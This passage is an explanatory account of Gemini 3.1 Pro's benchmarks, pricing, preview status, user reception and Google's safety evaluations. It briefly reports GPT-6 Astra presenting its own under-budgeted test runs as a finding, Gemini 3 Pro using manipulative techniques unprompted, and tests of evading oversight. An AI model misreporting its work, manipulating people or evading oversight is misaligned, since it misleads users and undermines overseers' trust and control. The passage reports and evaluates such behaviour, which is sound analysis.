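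GDPval-AA records only one verdict for each pair of responses, so its ratings can't separate good formatting from better content. Artificial Analysis's newer test, AA-Briefcase, rates analysis and presentation separately. GDPval-AA and APEX-Agents also cover different occupations, and Gemini may be weaker in the ones that APEX-Agents leaves out.

The disagreement continued after both tests changed their grading. By November 2026, Mercor was penalising hedged answers, and Artificial Analysis had replaced its single Gemini judge with a panel of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Gemini 4 models led all three professions in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, but Google's highest-ranked model on GDPval-AA, Gemini 4 Carbon, was 14th. These are different models from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their results make it unlikely that hedging or one biased judge caused the whole disagreement.

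Gemini 3.1 Pro was probably very good at finding and calculating specific answers, but less good at turning them into work that someone would choose over a rival's. APEX-Agents is more relevant to a bank that wants one figure from a folder of spreadsheets, and GDPval-AA to a company that wants a finished presentation.

### Browsing, tools and customer support

The other tests in this part of Google's table cover narrower skills. BrowseComp, from OpenAI, has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find on the web. A model has to search persistently, combine clues from several pages and drop leads that go nowhere. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.9%, up from Gemini 3 Pro's 59.2%, so it failed about a third as many questions. If it could search this well, its low rating on GDPval-AA probably had little to do with finding information.

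MCP Atlas tests whether a model can complete a job by choosing the right tools and using them in a sensible order. The tools are available through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. In τ2-bench, the customer-support simulation, the model talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and follows the company's rules. In the telecom part, the customer can also act, for example by changing a setting on a phone, so the model has to give instructions as well as use its own tools. Digital Applied's *Google Gemini 3.1 Pro* reproduces these scores from Google's table:

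| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Atlas | 69.2% | 54.1% | 61.3% | 59.5% |
| τ2-bench, retail | 90.8% | 85.3% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| τ2-bench, telecom | 99.3% | 98.0% | 97.9% | 99.3% |

On MCP Atlas, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored clearly higher than both Claude models and 15 points higher than its predecessor. Together with the BrowseComp result, this is good evidence that the update improved tool use. It doesn't fully answer the complaint that Google's models used tools inefficiently, because a model can reach the right result after many unnecessary steps.

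The τ2-bench results are much less informative. Gemini 3 Pro had already come close to saturating the telecom test, and on the retail test Gemini 3.1 Pro and the two Claude models scored within about a point of each other. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the telecom test in its index with a harder banking test, in which the model must also find information in a large collection of documents.

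Gemini 3.1 Pro did less well on an airline version of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ2-bench. *Provider*, from Princeton University's agent-testing project HAL, lists its score as 82.1%, compared with 71.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same version, and its consistency as 0.81 out of 1. The model's near-perfect telecom score therefore doesn't mean that a company could leave its customer support to it.

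## Price, access and the preview period

Google charged $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro on prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. At launch, it promised to make the model generally available "soon", but more than nine months later 3.1 Pro was still a preview.

### What developers pay

The table gives the API prices per million tokens from Google's price list as it stood in August 2026.

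| | Standard | Batch or Flex | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, prompt up to 200,000 tokens | $2.00 | $1.00 | $3.60 |
| Input, longer prompt | $4.00 | $2.00 | $7.20 |
| Output, prompt up to 200,000 tokens | $12.00 | $6.00 | $21.60 |
| Output, longer prompt | $18.00 | $9.00 | $32.40 |
| Cached input, prompt up to 200,000 tokens | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.36 |
| Cached input, longer prompt | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.72 |
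| Cache storage, per hour | $4.50 | $4.50 | $8.10 |

The Batch and Flex options halve the price of work that can wait. Priority costs 80% more than the standard service, and Google Cloud presents it as more consistent. Google added Flex and Priority on 1 April 2026, after the model's launch, according to its API change log (Google, 2026).

Caching can save money when many requests contain the same text. Google stores the text and charges a tenth of the normal input price each time the model reuses it, and it charges separately for storage.

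The higher rates apply to prompts over 200,000 tokens, and they seem to cover the whole request, not only the tokens above that threshold. A prompt of 200,000 tokens costs $0.40, while a slightly longer one costs about $0.80 and makes the answer 50% more expensive. Trimming a prompt that is just over the threshold can therefore save money.

Developers get 5,000 free web searches a month, shared across the Gemini 3 models, and then pay an extra $14 per thousand. One request can trigger several searches, and Google bills each one. The API has no free tier for 3.1 Pro, although it has one for many of Google's smaller models.

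Google's output price includes the tokens the model uses for reasoning, which can far outnumber those in the answer. At $0.96 per task, an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle used up to 80,000 output tokens. The largest possible answer grid has only 900 cells, so nearly all the money paid for reasoning.

### Two example bills

These examples use invented token counts and Google's standard prices. In the first, someone sends the model 120,000 words of contracts and asks a question about them. The model reasons for 8,000 tokens and answers in about 375 words.

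| Item | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and question | 160,000 | $0.320 |
| Reasoning | 8,000 | $0.096 |
| Visible answer | 500 | $0.006 |
| Total | 168,500 | $0.422 |

The reasoning costs 16 times as much as the answer, but the contracts account for three-quarters of the bill. Doubling the length of the contracts would push the prompt past the 200,000-token threshold and raise the total to $1.43, which is 3.4 times the original cost.

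Caching the contracts would reduce the cost of each further question about them by $0.288, but storing them for an hour would cost $0.72. Caching therefore saves money from the third follow-up question in that hour. Ten questions would cost about $2.35 with caching and $4.22 without.

The second example is a coding session in which an agent takes 40 steps. It starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 3,000 tokens to the record, mostly the output of commands. At each step the agent sends the whole record back to the model, so the total input is

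40 × 20,000 + 3,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 39) = 3,140,000 tokens

Only 137,000 of those tokens are new when the agent sends them. Suppose the model also produces 1,500 tokens of reasoning and 300 tokens of visible output at each step:

| Item | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 137,000 | $0.27 | $0.27 |
| Repeated input | 3,003,000 | $6.01 | $0.60 |
| Reasoning | 60,000 | $0.72 | $0.72 |
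| Visible output | 12,000 | $0.14 | $0.14 |
| Total | 3,212,000 | $7.14 | $1.74 |

The last column is a best case because it assumes that every repeated token comes from the cache. It also excludes storage, which would add at most $0.62 for a one-hour session.

Repeated input is by far the largest cost without caching, but with caching the largest is reasoning, at 41% of the bill. A developer who estimated the output cost from the visible text alone would expect to pay $0.14 instead of the actual $0.86.

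Fixing a single mistake can use up almost all the money saved by reducing reasoning. If the low thinking level cut reasoning to 500 tokens per step, the developer would save $0.48 over 40 steps, but ten extra steps to fix a mistake would cost about $0.46, even with caching.

### Thinking levels and the "customtools" version

Developers set the thinking level in each request. Gemini 2.5 Pro used a thinking budget instead, which daily.dev lists among the features Google replaced. The budget was a number of tokens, so it gave developers more control over the cost of a request. They can still cap the output length, but a low cap can stop the model before it reaches an answer, as it did in the GPQA Diamond run with a 2,048-token limit.

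On launch day Google also released a second version of the model, `gemini-3.1-pro-preview-customtools`. Google says this version is better at prioritising a developer's own tools, and meant it for people who give an agent both those tools and bash, a common command line.

The choice of tool matters because a command line can do almost anything. If a company's file-reading tool checks permissions and records each file opened, an agent that reads files through bash instead could bypass both. Google's decision to offer a separate version suggests that the ordinary model used bash too often, which would fit the complaints about how Google's models used tools. Both versions cost the same.

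### Where people could use it

Google released the model in most of its AI products on the same day:

| Product | What it is | Who got 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Google's chatbot | Consumers, with higher limits for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers |
| NotebookLM | A tool for questioning one's own documents | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers only |
| AI Studio and the Gemini API | A website for trying models, and access for other software | Developers |
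| Gemini CLI | A coding agent for the terminal | Developers |
| Antigravity | A platform for developing software with agents | Developers |
| Android Studio | Software for building Android apps | Developers |
| Vertex AI | Google Cloud's platform for building AI applications | Businesses |
| Gemini Enterprise | Google's AI service for workplaces | Businesses |

Google later changed two of these arrangements. In April, Google Cloud made Vertex AI part of a new product, Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. In the autumn, Google ended free access to its stronger models in the Gemini app. *Google removes free access to Gemini Flash and Pro on October 9* (Moon, 2026) reported that people without a subscription would lose both Flash and Pro.

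Google also built its own products on the preview. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) name 3.1 Pro as the model behind a research agent announced in April. In August, 3.1 Pro was one of two models available in CodeMender, an agent that finds and fixes security flaws in software.

### What preview status means

Google Cloud calls a finished release a stable model. It supports stable models for use in production, meaning in software that customers depend on, and typically gives each one a retirement date when it is released. Preview models come with weaker commitments. Google warns that they may change before they become stable and that they have tighter rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send in a given time.

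Google can also shut down preview models at short notice. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user Vu_Thanh_Tung asked about the risks of building a client's system on a different preview model. A respondent said the minimum notice before a shutdown is two weeks and recommended stable models for business use. The respondent also said that a stable version gets a new name, so developers have to update their software even if the model behaves the same way, but did not answer Vu_Thanh_Tung's question about whether previews lack an uptime guarantee.

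Google said it released the model as a preview to validate the update and improve the model's work as an agent. Those reasons were sensible, given the model's uneven results on agent tests, but they are harder to reconcile with how quickly Google then withdrew the alternative.

### The first weeks

On 26 February, a week after releasing 3.1 Pro, Google announced that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March, which gave developers 11 days to move. One developer pointed out on the company's forum that this was less than the promised two weeks, which would have lasted until 12 March. Google kept to its date and shut the model down on 9 March.

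Some developers could not get Gemini 3.1 Pro to work reliably. In the forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, one wrote that the new model was "not at all available" however often they tried. They had not had this problem with 3 Pro, and eight people liked the post. Another user complained that batch requests never finished. A third reported that an Android app kept timing out while waiting for 3.1 Pro, though it had also done so with 3 Pro.

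ModelsLab, a company that sells access to AI models, described similar problems: 503 errors (which mean a server is overloaded or otherwise unavailable), waits of more than 30 seconds for the first token, and loops in which the model kept reasoning without answering. A loop that used 60,000 reasoning tokens would cost $0.72.

These reports are good evidence that capacity problems occurred, but they don't show how common the problems were. People whose requests succeed rarely post about it, and ModelsLab had an interest in making Google look unreliable. None of the reports gives a failure rate or the exact rate limits that customers faced.

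As of 9 March, the old name for Gemini 3 Pro, `gemini-3-pro-preview`, pointed to 3.1 Pro, according to Google's change log. Requests under that name should therefore have reached the new model, so ModelsLab was probably wrong to write that requests to Gemini 3 Pro began to fail that day. Some may have failed because the new model was overloaded.

The redirect kept software running, but it also changed the underlying model without any action by the developer, so an application tuned to 3 Pro could start to behave differently overnight. Any researcher who tested "Gemini 3 Pro" through the API under its old name after 9 March would have measured 3.1 Pro, perhaps without realizing it.

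### Still a preview in December

Google never made Gemini 3.1 Pro generally available, as far as its release records show. There is no such entry in the API change log, including the later updates, up to 3 December 2026, collected in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), or in Google Cloud's notes, which run to 23 November. Both records announce general availability for other models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a much cheaper model, went from preview to general release in about two months, and Gemini 4 Argon was generally available in the API on 13 October.

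The model was almost certainly still available in early December. On 16 November, Google Cloud listed `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` among the models customers could run in a new half-price tier, which aims to finish each job within 24 hours. The records show no shutdown after that date.

Google hasn't explained in these records why the preview lasted so long. It may have decided to put its effort into newer models. The delay made things difficult for businesses that use only stable models. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, another thread on Google's developer forum, a team running Gemini 2.5 in production asked which stable models would replace it. Google planned to begin retiring the older models in June, and 3.1 Pro was still a preview.

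Google kept Gemini 2.5 Pro running for longer than that, but on 1 December it began sending requests for the model to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a stable model from its faster, cheaper line. Developers who wanted a stable model from the top of Google's range had to move to Gemini 4, which cost more per token once an introductory offer ended on 30 November. According to Releasebot's copy of the change log, the standard price of Gemini 4 Carbon is $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, compared with $2 and $12 for 3.1 Pro.

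## User votes and reports from people who worked with it

Gemini 3.1 Pro did less well with users than on benchmarks. In blind votes it ranked close to first for text but only sixth or seventh for coding. People who described working with it often praised its single answers and complained about its work on longer tasks.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

On the website Arena, formerly called LM Arena, users type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. AI Info Trend's *Which AI Model Reigns Supreme in 2026?* explains that Arena converts the votes into ratings with a method called Bradley-Terry. The ratings work like the Elo ratings in the coding and office-work tests, so a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%. Arena picks the ratings that best fit all the votes, so it can compare two models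 that have rarely been paired.

The prompts come from users, so there is no fixed set of questions for a company to train on. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), a bank's summary of the site, reports over 3.5 million votes and 250 million conversations as of 8 April. That is roughly one vote for every 70 conversations, so the ratings reflect the minority of users who vote.

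### Near the top for text, lower for coding

On launch day, 3.1 Pro tied for first place in Arena's text ranking with a rating of 1500, according to Latent Space (2026), a newsletter that summarises online discussion of AI. Ars Technica's *Google announces Gemini 3.1 Pro, says it's better at complex problem-solving* put it four points behind Claude Opus 4.6, at 1504. Both can be right if Arena treats models as tied when their margins of error overlap. Ars Technica also noted that Google had often boasted of topping this ranking with a new model, but could not do so this time.

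The number of votes gives a rough margin of error. For a model that wins about half its contests, the standard error of its rating after n votes is about

347 / √n

A four-point gap at launch meant very little because a new model has few votes. With 3,000 votes, for example, the 95% margin would be about 12 points either way. AI Info Trend later listed Gemini at 1493 from 14,677 votes and the reasoning version of Opus 4.6 at 1502 from 11,801, each with a margin of about six points. The nine-point gap is 2.1 standard errors, and two equally popular models would be that far apart only about 4% of the time. Opus was probably ahead, but by so little that voters would choose it about 51 times in 100. Gemini was still third on 8 April, behind two versions of Opus 4.6.

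The gain over Gemini 3 Pro was small too. AIgazine reported a rise of 13 points, which means voters would prefer the newer model about 52 times in 100. On GDPval-AA, the office-work test, the same comparison gave 67 in 100. Both models can probably handle most of what people type into Arena, so better reasoning wins few extra votes there.

AIgazine also reported that the model rose five places in coding, four in mathematics and three in following instructions. These rises may reflect small differences in score, since a single point separated third place from fourth in AI Info Trend's list.

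3.1 Pro did worse in Arena's separate ranking for code. Latent Space listed it sixth on launch day, and *Gemini Takes the Lead* listed it seventh. Neither gave a rating or margin, and a few new votes or one new model could explain the one-place difference. The models ahead of it included Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and the older Opus 4.5. Latent Space also called this ranking WebDev Arena, so voters were probably judging websites and small applications. That is a different skill from solving contest problems, where Gemini had the highest rating in Google's table.

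Votes can be misleading because, as Ars Technica noted, people can prefer an answer that is only superficially convincing. For example, someone who asks for a summary of a tax rule may choose the clearer answer without noticing that it gives the wrong threshold. A short conversation also can't show whether a model loses track of a job after 40 steps.

User votes can differ widely from results on tests of work. In the April ranking, Gemini 3 Pro was fifth and a chat version of GPT-5.2 was eighth, although GPT-5.2 had beaten Gemini 3 Pro by 267 points on GDPval-AA, a test of office work. The comparison isn't exact, because the chat version may have reasoned less than the version tested on GDPval-AA.

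### What practitioners reported

The fullest collection of first-hand reports is in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, which quotes or mentions 18 named people. The comments are undated, but they seem to cover the first few weeks after release, since the article mentions Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google released in March. The table shows how many people raised each of the most common themes. Some people appear in more than one row.

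| What people reported | Number of people, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Very good animated graphics or interface design | 4 |
| Imperfect obedience, or too much initiative | 4 |
| Very strong single answers | 3 |
| At most a slight overall improvement on Gemini 3 Pro | 3 |
| The same faults as earlier Gemini models | 3 |
| Better tool use than earlier Gemini models | 2 |
| Acting on too little context | 2 |

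The praise for graphics matches what Google chose to demonstrate at launch. Dominik Lukes recommended the model to anyone who wanted a complex drawing of abstract shapes and could wait six minutes for it. Willison had waited about as long for his pelican. Leon Lin was equally enthusiastic about an interface that the model produced in one attempt. But another tester, Chong-U, was underwhelmed by a simulation of the solar system.

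Other praise came from one person each. Ben Schulz said the model found bugs in his data pipeline quickly. Medo42 found it as good as Gemini 3 Pro at reading handwriting, and got their best transcript yet of a Scrabble board, with two tiles out of place. Leo Abstract didn't find it noticeably smarter but thought it handled large texts better, which is consistent with its higher score on the long-document test at up to 128,000 tokens.

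Most complaints were about how the model behaved on longer jobs. Schulz said it started coding when it should have asked for context. Lukes found it "too wilful and headlong" to trust with his main agent work. Another user, typebulb, said it quickly solved a problem that Opus 4.6 struggled with, but then botched edits to existing code, ignored instructions and made bad assumptions. Typebulb compared it to "a genius who struggles with office work" and also found Google's command-line tool unreliable.

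Aldo Cortesi wrote one of the more careful accounts after using the model in Gemini CLI for five hours. He thought its tool calls and instruction following were both "better but not great", and judged it worse than Claude or Codex at planning and writing code.

Petr Baudis described stranger failures. The model sometimes returned nothing, repeated "Done." for about 10,000 tokens, or produced text expressing existential dread. Such failures matter far more to a company running thousands of automated requests than to someone in a chat window, who can ask again.

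### Favourable reports and the case that people undervalued it

Baudis nonetheless called it the "highest IQ model out there" and wanted to use it, partly because it was cheaper than Claude Sonnet. He complained that Google had let a very capable model down. Eleanor Berger said at first that errors and rate limits had kept most people from doing serious work with it. Once capacity improved, she found it "definitely very smart" and better with tools than earlier Gemini models, though she disliked its taste in code.

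Latent Space collected more good reports on launch day. One developer said 3.1 Pro had beaten GPT and Claude at improving a compiler. A Reddit user built a space exploration game with it in about 20 prompts, the first of which went on debugging. Another, Arthesia, gave it a 75,000-token input with detailed instructions for formatting the output. Gemini 3 Pro had failed this task every time, but 3.1 Pro got it right. This report is more useful than most because it compares the two models on the same task, though it covers only one person's task.

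Oriol Vinyals, a Google DeepMind researcher, argued that benchmarks can't measure some of the improvements, such as the quality of SVG drawings. He had an interest in saying so, but Voxelbench, which Mowshowitz cites, provides some outside support. It ranks models by the scenes they build from small cubes, and it gave 3.1 Pro 1725 points, GPT-5.2 1531 and Opus 4.6 1492. If these are ordinary Elo ratings, Gemini would win about three-quarters of its contests with GPT-5.2.

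### How far to trust the reports

Eighteen people are far too few to estimate how common any fault was. They also chose to comment, and Mowshowitz chose whom to quote. He says he almost never uses Google's top subscription and keeps it only because he writes about AI full time. At least one of the 18, Dusto, had not tried the model properly. Another, Miles Brundage, appears only because he cancelled that subscription.

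Several of the critics already relied on Claude or Codex and had developed their instructions and habits around those products, which puts a new product at a disadvantage. They also used Gemini in different ways. Cortesi worked in Gemini CLI, Schulz used the app, and Medo42 ran quick tests without an agent. Two people with opposite opinions may therefore in practice have used different products.

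Latent Space covers more sources, including 544 Twitter accounts, 12 subreddits and 24 Discord servers. However, GPT-5.2 wrote the summary of the Discord discussions, and most launch-day opinions are based on a few hours' use. The summary mentions complaints of "laziness" but not how many people made them.

Still, people with no obvious reason to agree reported the same pattern of good single answers and poor long sessions, and the test results match it. These reports are decent evidence of the kind of work the model failed at, though weak evidence of how often it failed.

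### Why a high-scoring model got a lukewarm reception

Some people at launch suspected that Google had aimed its training at benchmarks. A milder explanation is more plausible, that the model improved most on tasks where a program can check the answer, because reinforcement learning works best there. This would fit the large gains on puzzles and contest problems. It would also fit the difference between the model's results on APEX-Agents, where a terse correct answer gets full marks, and GDPval-AA, where a judge compares finished documents. Artificial Analysis found the biggest improvements in reasoning and knowledge, coding, and avoiding hallucinations.

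Schulz's experience with physics may be another example. He thought the model knew less theoretical physics than Claude and ChatGPT, yet it led by more than five points on the CritPt problems. Working out one checkable answer is different from discussing string theory with someone who knows the subject. Because the CritPt problems are unpublished, the result also counts against the simpler charge that Google had merely trained the model to pass familiar tests.

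Baudis blamed the final stage of training, in which a company teaches a model how to behave. He thought Google was using poor rubrics, the criteria for grading a model's answers. There is slight support for this in Gemini's failure to come first on Artificial Analysis's instruction-following test, and in Google's release of a second version that was better at choosing a developer's own tools. But the much lower hallucination rate suggests that Google can change behaviour in this stage of training. Another user, Kromem, thought the model was becoming more coherent and expected it to get interesting after two more generations.

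The software around the model, called a harness, probably explains part of the trouble with coding agents. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an outside developer's harness raised Gemini's score by almost 12 points, so an unreliable command-line tool could have lowered users' opinions of the model. According to Mowshowitz's article, subscription pricing pushes people towards each company's own software, so few of them would have tried a better harness. But the harness can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini also trailed on GDPval-AA, where every model used the same harness.

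Launch problems explain some of the early silence. On the first day, Latent Space recorded complaints that Antigravity, Gemini CLI and Google's coding assistant were unavailable or still running an older model, and the capacity errors lasted longer. These problems would have put people off trying the model on long jobs, but they don't explain its low ratings in tests it completed.

Habit is the hardest explanation to test. Dusto ranked Gemini last among the three main companies' models because of past disappointments and saw no reason to try it without a huge improvement in agent work. A self-described Google fan commenting on Mowshowitz's article called the Gemini models "a perfect example of how benchmarks don't reflect real world usage".

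Arena voters can't see which model they are judging, so Gemini should do well there if reputation is its main problem. It did for text, finishing within a few points of the top, but it ranked sixth or seventh for code. Some chat users may therefore have passed over Gemini out of habit, but developers seem to have had better reasons for preferring its rivals.

### Epoch AI's hand-graded test of real work

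Later evidence suggests that other companies' models also show a gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six newer models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that top the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The study grew out of a smaller experiment in February 2026, in which Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his own job to AI. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, he wrote that an article by Claude Opus 4.5 looked acceptable but had so many problems that he would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

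For an earlier round in October, the researchers set 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data tools and research planning. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explained in *The Epoch Brief* that each model got about the same background as a new employee, its own workspace and one attempt without human help. This is much closer to a real assignment than an exam question is, but 11 tasks from one research group can't represent office work in general.

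In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They stressed that such work still fails, since someone has to find and repair the rest. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models. A benchmark that checked only whether the code ran would not have detected this error.

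Models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on those that needed judgement. Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmarks can make models look more useful than they are: many compare a model with older models instead of with people, they tend to test work that is easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models to do well on them. Better models do become more useful for individual tasks, though. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the study because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that job.

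The general gap doesn't explain why users in February preferred Claude or Codex to Gemini, since those models had it too. The reputation of Google's models for doing better on tests than in real work has outlasted 3.1 Pro. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, and judged Google's Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement "but still overrated".

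## Safety tests and what Google disclosed

Google tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro could help someone cause severe harm, for example through a major cyberattack. It concluded that the model reached none of the danger levels in Google's safety framework, although it had again passed the early-warning threshold for hacking. The results take up three pages of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Critics objected to the lack of detail and to Google releasing the Deep Think upgrade a week earlier without any safety results.

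### Danger levels and early warnings

Google released the model under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). The framework centres on critical capability levels, or CCLs. A CCL is a level of ability at which a model could enable severe harm without added safeguards. There are CCLs in five domains:

| Domain | A model reaches the level if it... |
|---|---|
| Weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear) | gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
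| Hacking | gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to do the same |
| Manipulation | can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |
| AI research | can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost, or has already made AI progress much faster |
| Misalignment | understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its undermining human control |

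Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google calls its approach to misalignment exploratory and has not tied those levels to explicit rules about acceptable risk.

The levels are descriptions, so Google's experts have to judge whether test results show that a model has reached one. For each CCL, Google also sets an alert threshold, a lower test result that triggers further testing. It calls the gap between the two a safety buffer. Suppose a CCL corresponds to 100 points on a test, and Google expects models to gain at most 20 points before it tests again. It would set the alert threshold at 80. If a model scored 75, a 20-point gain would put its successor at 95, so Google could assume that no model would reach the CCL before the next round of tests.

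That reasoning fails if models improve faster than Google expects, and Gemini Pro's ARC-AGI-2 score had risen by 46 points in three months. A higher score on puzzles does not necessarily mean more dangerous abilities, and the safety results changed unevenly. The main manipulation figure stayed the same and the AI research score rose by 22%, but progress on a particular test can be very fast, as the model scored almost 100% on three misalignment tests that no earlier model had solved consistently.

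The framework has some protection against this. Google tests at regular intervals and whenever it detects a significant jump in capability, and it can move the alert thresholds if the buffer looks too small. It ran a full evaluation of 3.1 Pro rather than relying on the older model's results. Outsiders still can't check whether the buffer is wide enough, because Google's published results include neither the threshold scores nor an estimate of how much progress it expects between tests.

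Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for hacking in 2025, so Google now has to show that each stronger model falls short of the Critical Capability Level (CCL) itself.

Google has also changed how it assesses the weapons domain. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold in this domain, and Google needed further analysis to rule out that it had reached the CCL. Google then revised the framework to focus more on likely real-world harm and less on ability in isolation, and Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold under the new rules. The new method may well be better, but readers can't tell how much of the result comes from the model and how much from the revision.

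### The results in brief

The table compares the two Gemini models. Google tested 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode in every domain, and also tested it without Deep Think in the hacking domain.

| Domain | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 3.1 Pro reached alert threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Accurate, occasionally actionable | Highly accurate and actionable, but incomplete | No |
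| Hacking | 11 of 12 hard challenges, 0 of 13 harder ones | Better than 3 Pro, no figures | Yes |
| Manipulation | Maximum odds ratio of 3.6 | Maximum odds ratio of 3.6 | No |
| AI research | 1.04 on RE-Bench | 1.27 on RE-Bench | No |
| Misalignment | 3 of 11 awareness tests, 1 of 4 stealth tests | Almost 100% on three awareness tests, inconsistent on others | No |

### Weapons

Google tested Gemini 3 Pro with multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and had experts try to get more help from it than an internet search provides. The model mostly saved time. Its answers were generally accurate but lacked the novelty and detail that a person with limited resources would need.

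Google's wording for 3.1 Pro is less reassuring. It described the older model's information as "accurate and occasionally actionable", but calls the newer model's "highly accurate and actionable". 3.1 Pro stays below the CCL because it still fails to give novel or sufficiently complete instructions for critical stages. It is probably closer to the CCL than the older model was, though two short descriptions are a poor way to measure the difference.

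Google DeepMind also acknowledged that such tests are an uncertain guide to real harm, because laboratory work requires practical skills that are hard to learn from text. For Gemini 3 Pro, it therefore considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices using AI models with novices using only the internet. That trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro, two models older than 3.1 Pro.

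### Hacking

In Google's hacking tests, an agent has to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The first set has 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, and each covers a single skill. The second has 13 harder challenges, each simulating a whole attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first set, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, but it completed none of the 13 simulated attacks. It solved two of the 11 through unintended shortcuts, but Google counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them without the shortcuts.

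Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each challenge and counted a challenge as solved if one attempt succeeded. A model that succeeded on only 2% of attempts would therefore usually get credit:

1 − 0.98^75 ≈ 0.78, or 78%

This scoring makes sense when the concern is a persistent attacker, but it means 11 out of 12 is not the model's success rate per attempt. It also makes the zero on the simulated attacks more informative. If Google allowed 75 attempts there too, a model with a 4% chance of success per attempt would have had only about a 5% chance of failing a given challenge every time.

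For 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind reported "an increase in cyber capabilities" but gave no numbers, so readers can't tell whether the model completed none of the 13 simulated attacks or several. This is the most serious omission in the card, because hacking is the only domain where the model had passed the alert threshold, and the conclusion depends entirely on the further tests.

Deep Think did "considerably worse" than the ordinary model once Google took its cost into account, and no better even with a lot of computation. Google considers cost because it assesses hacking risk by how much a model would reduce the expense of an attack. On the ARC puzzles, Deep Think cost about 14 times as much per task. At that ratio, an attacker could buy 14 ordinary attempts for the price of one with Deep Think. If each ordinary attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of the 14 would succeed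 77% of the time, so Deep Think would need a 77% chance of success on its single attempt to match them. Repeated attempts suit hacking because an attacker can usually tell when one has worked.

### Manipulation

When Google evaluated Gemini 3 Pro, it tested manipulation in an experiment with 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that was told to persuade them of a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Google measured both groups' opinions before and after, and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

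The result is an odds ratio. Odds compare the number of people who change their minds with the number who don't. Suppose 20 out of 100 flashcard readers changed their minds, which makes the odds 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 3.6 would raise the odds to 0.9 for people who talked to the chatbot, and

0.9 / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.47

so about 47 out of 100 would change their minds. That is a large effect, but it is 2.4 times as many people, not 3.6 times as many.

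Gemini 3.1 Pro's highest odds ratio on the measures of belief was 3.6, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. This is weak evidence that the two models are equally persuasive, because a study this size could easily fail to detect a moderate difference. With groups of 421 and 189 people and the rates in the example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.4 to 5.4. The card also gives no result for petitions or donations.

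The flashcard comparison is also weak because a conversation lets the persuader answer objections, so an honest human might beat a set of flashcards too. The experiment shows that the chatbot changed minds, but not whether it did so through manipulation or ordinary argument. In Google's separate test of how often models use manipulative techniques, Gemini 3 Pro used them more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when nobody had told it to persuade, though it was no more effective.

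### AI research

RE-Bench is a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that each take a skilled person several hours. Google left out two that need internet access. An agent gets 16 two-hour attempts at each task, and on most tasks its best attempt counts. Google scales the scores so that 1 matches a human expert's solution.

Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one task, the agent has to make a program for training a language model run faster without changing what it does. The original program took 300 seconds, the human solution took 94, and Gemini's took 47.

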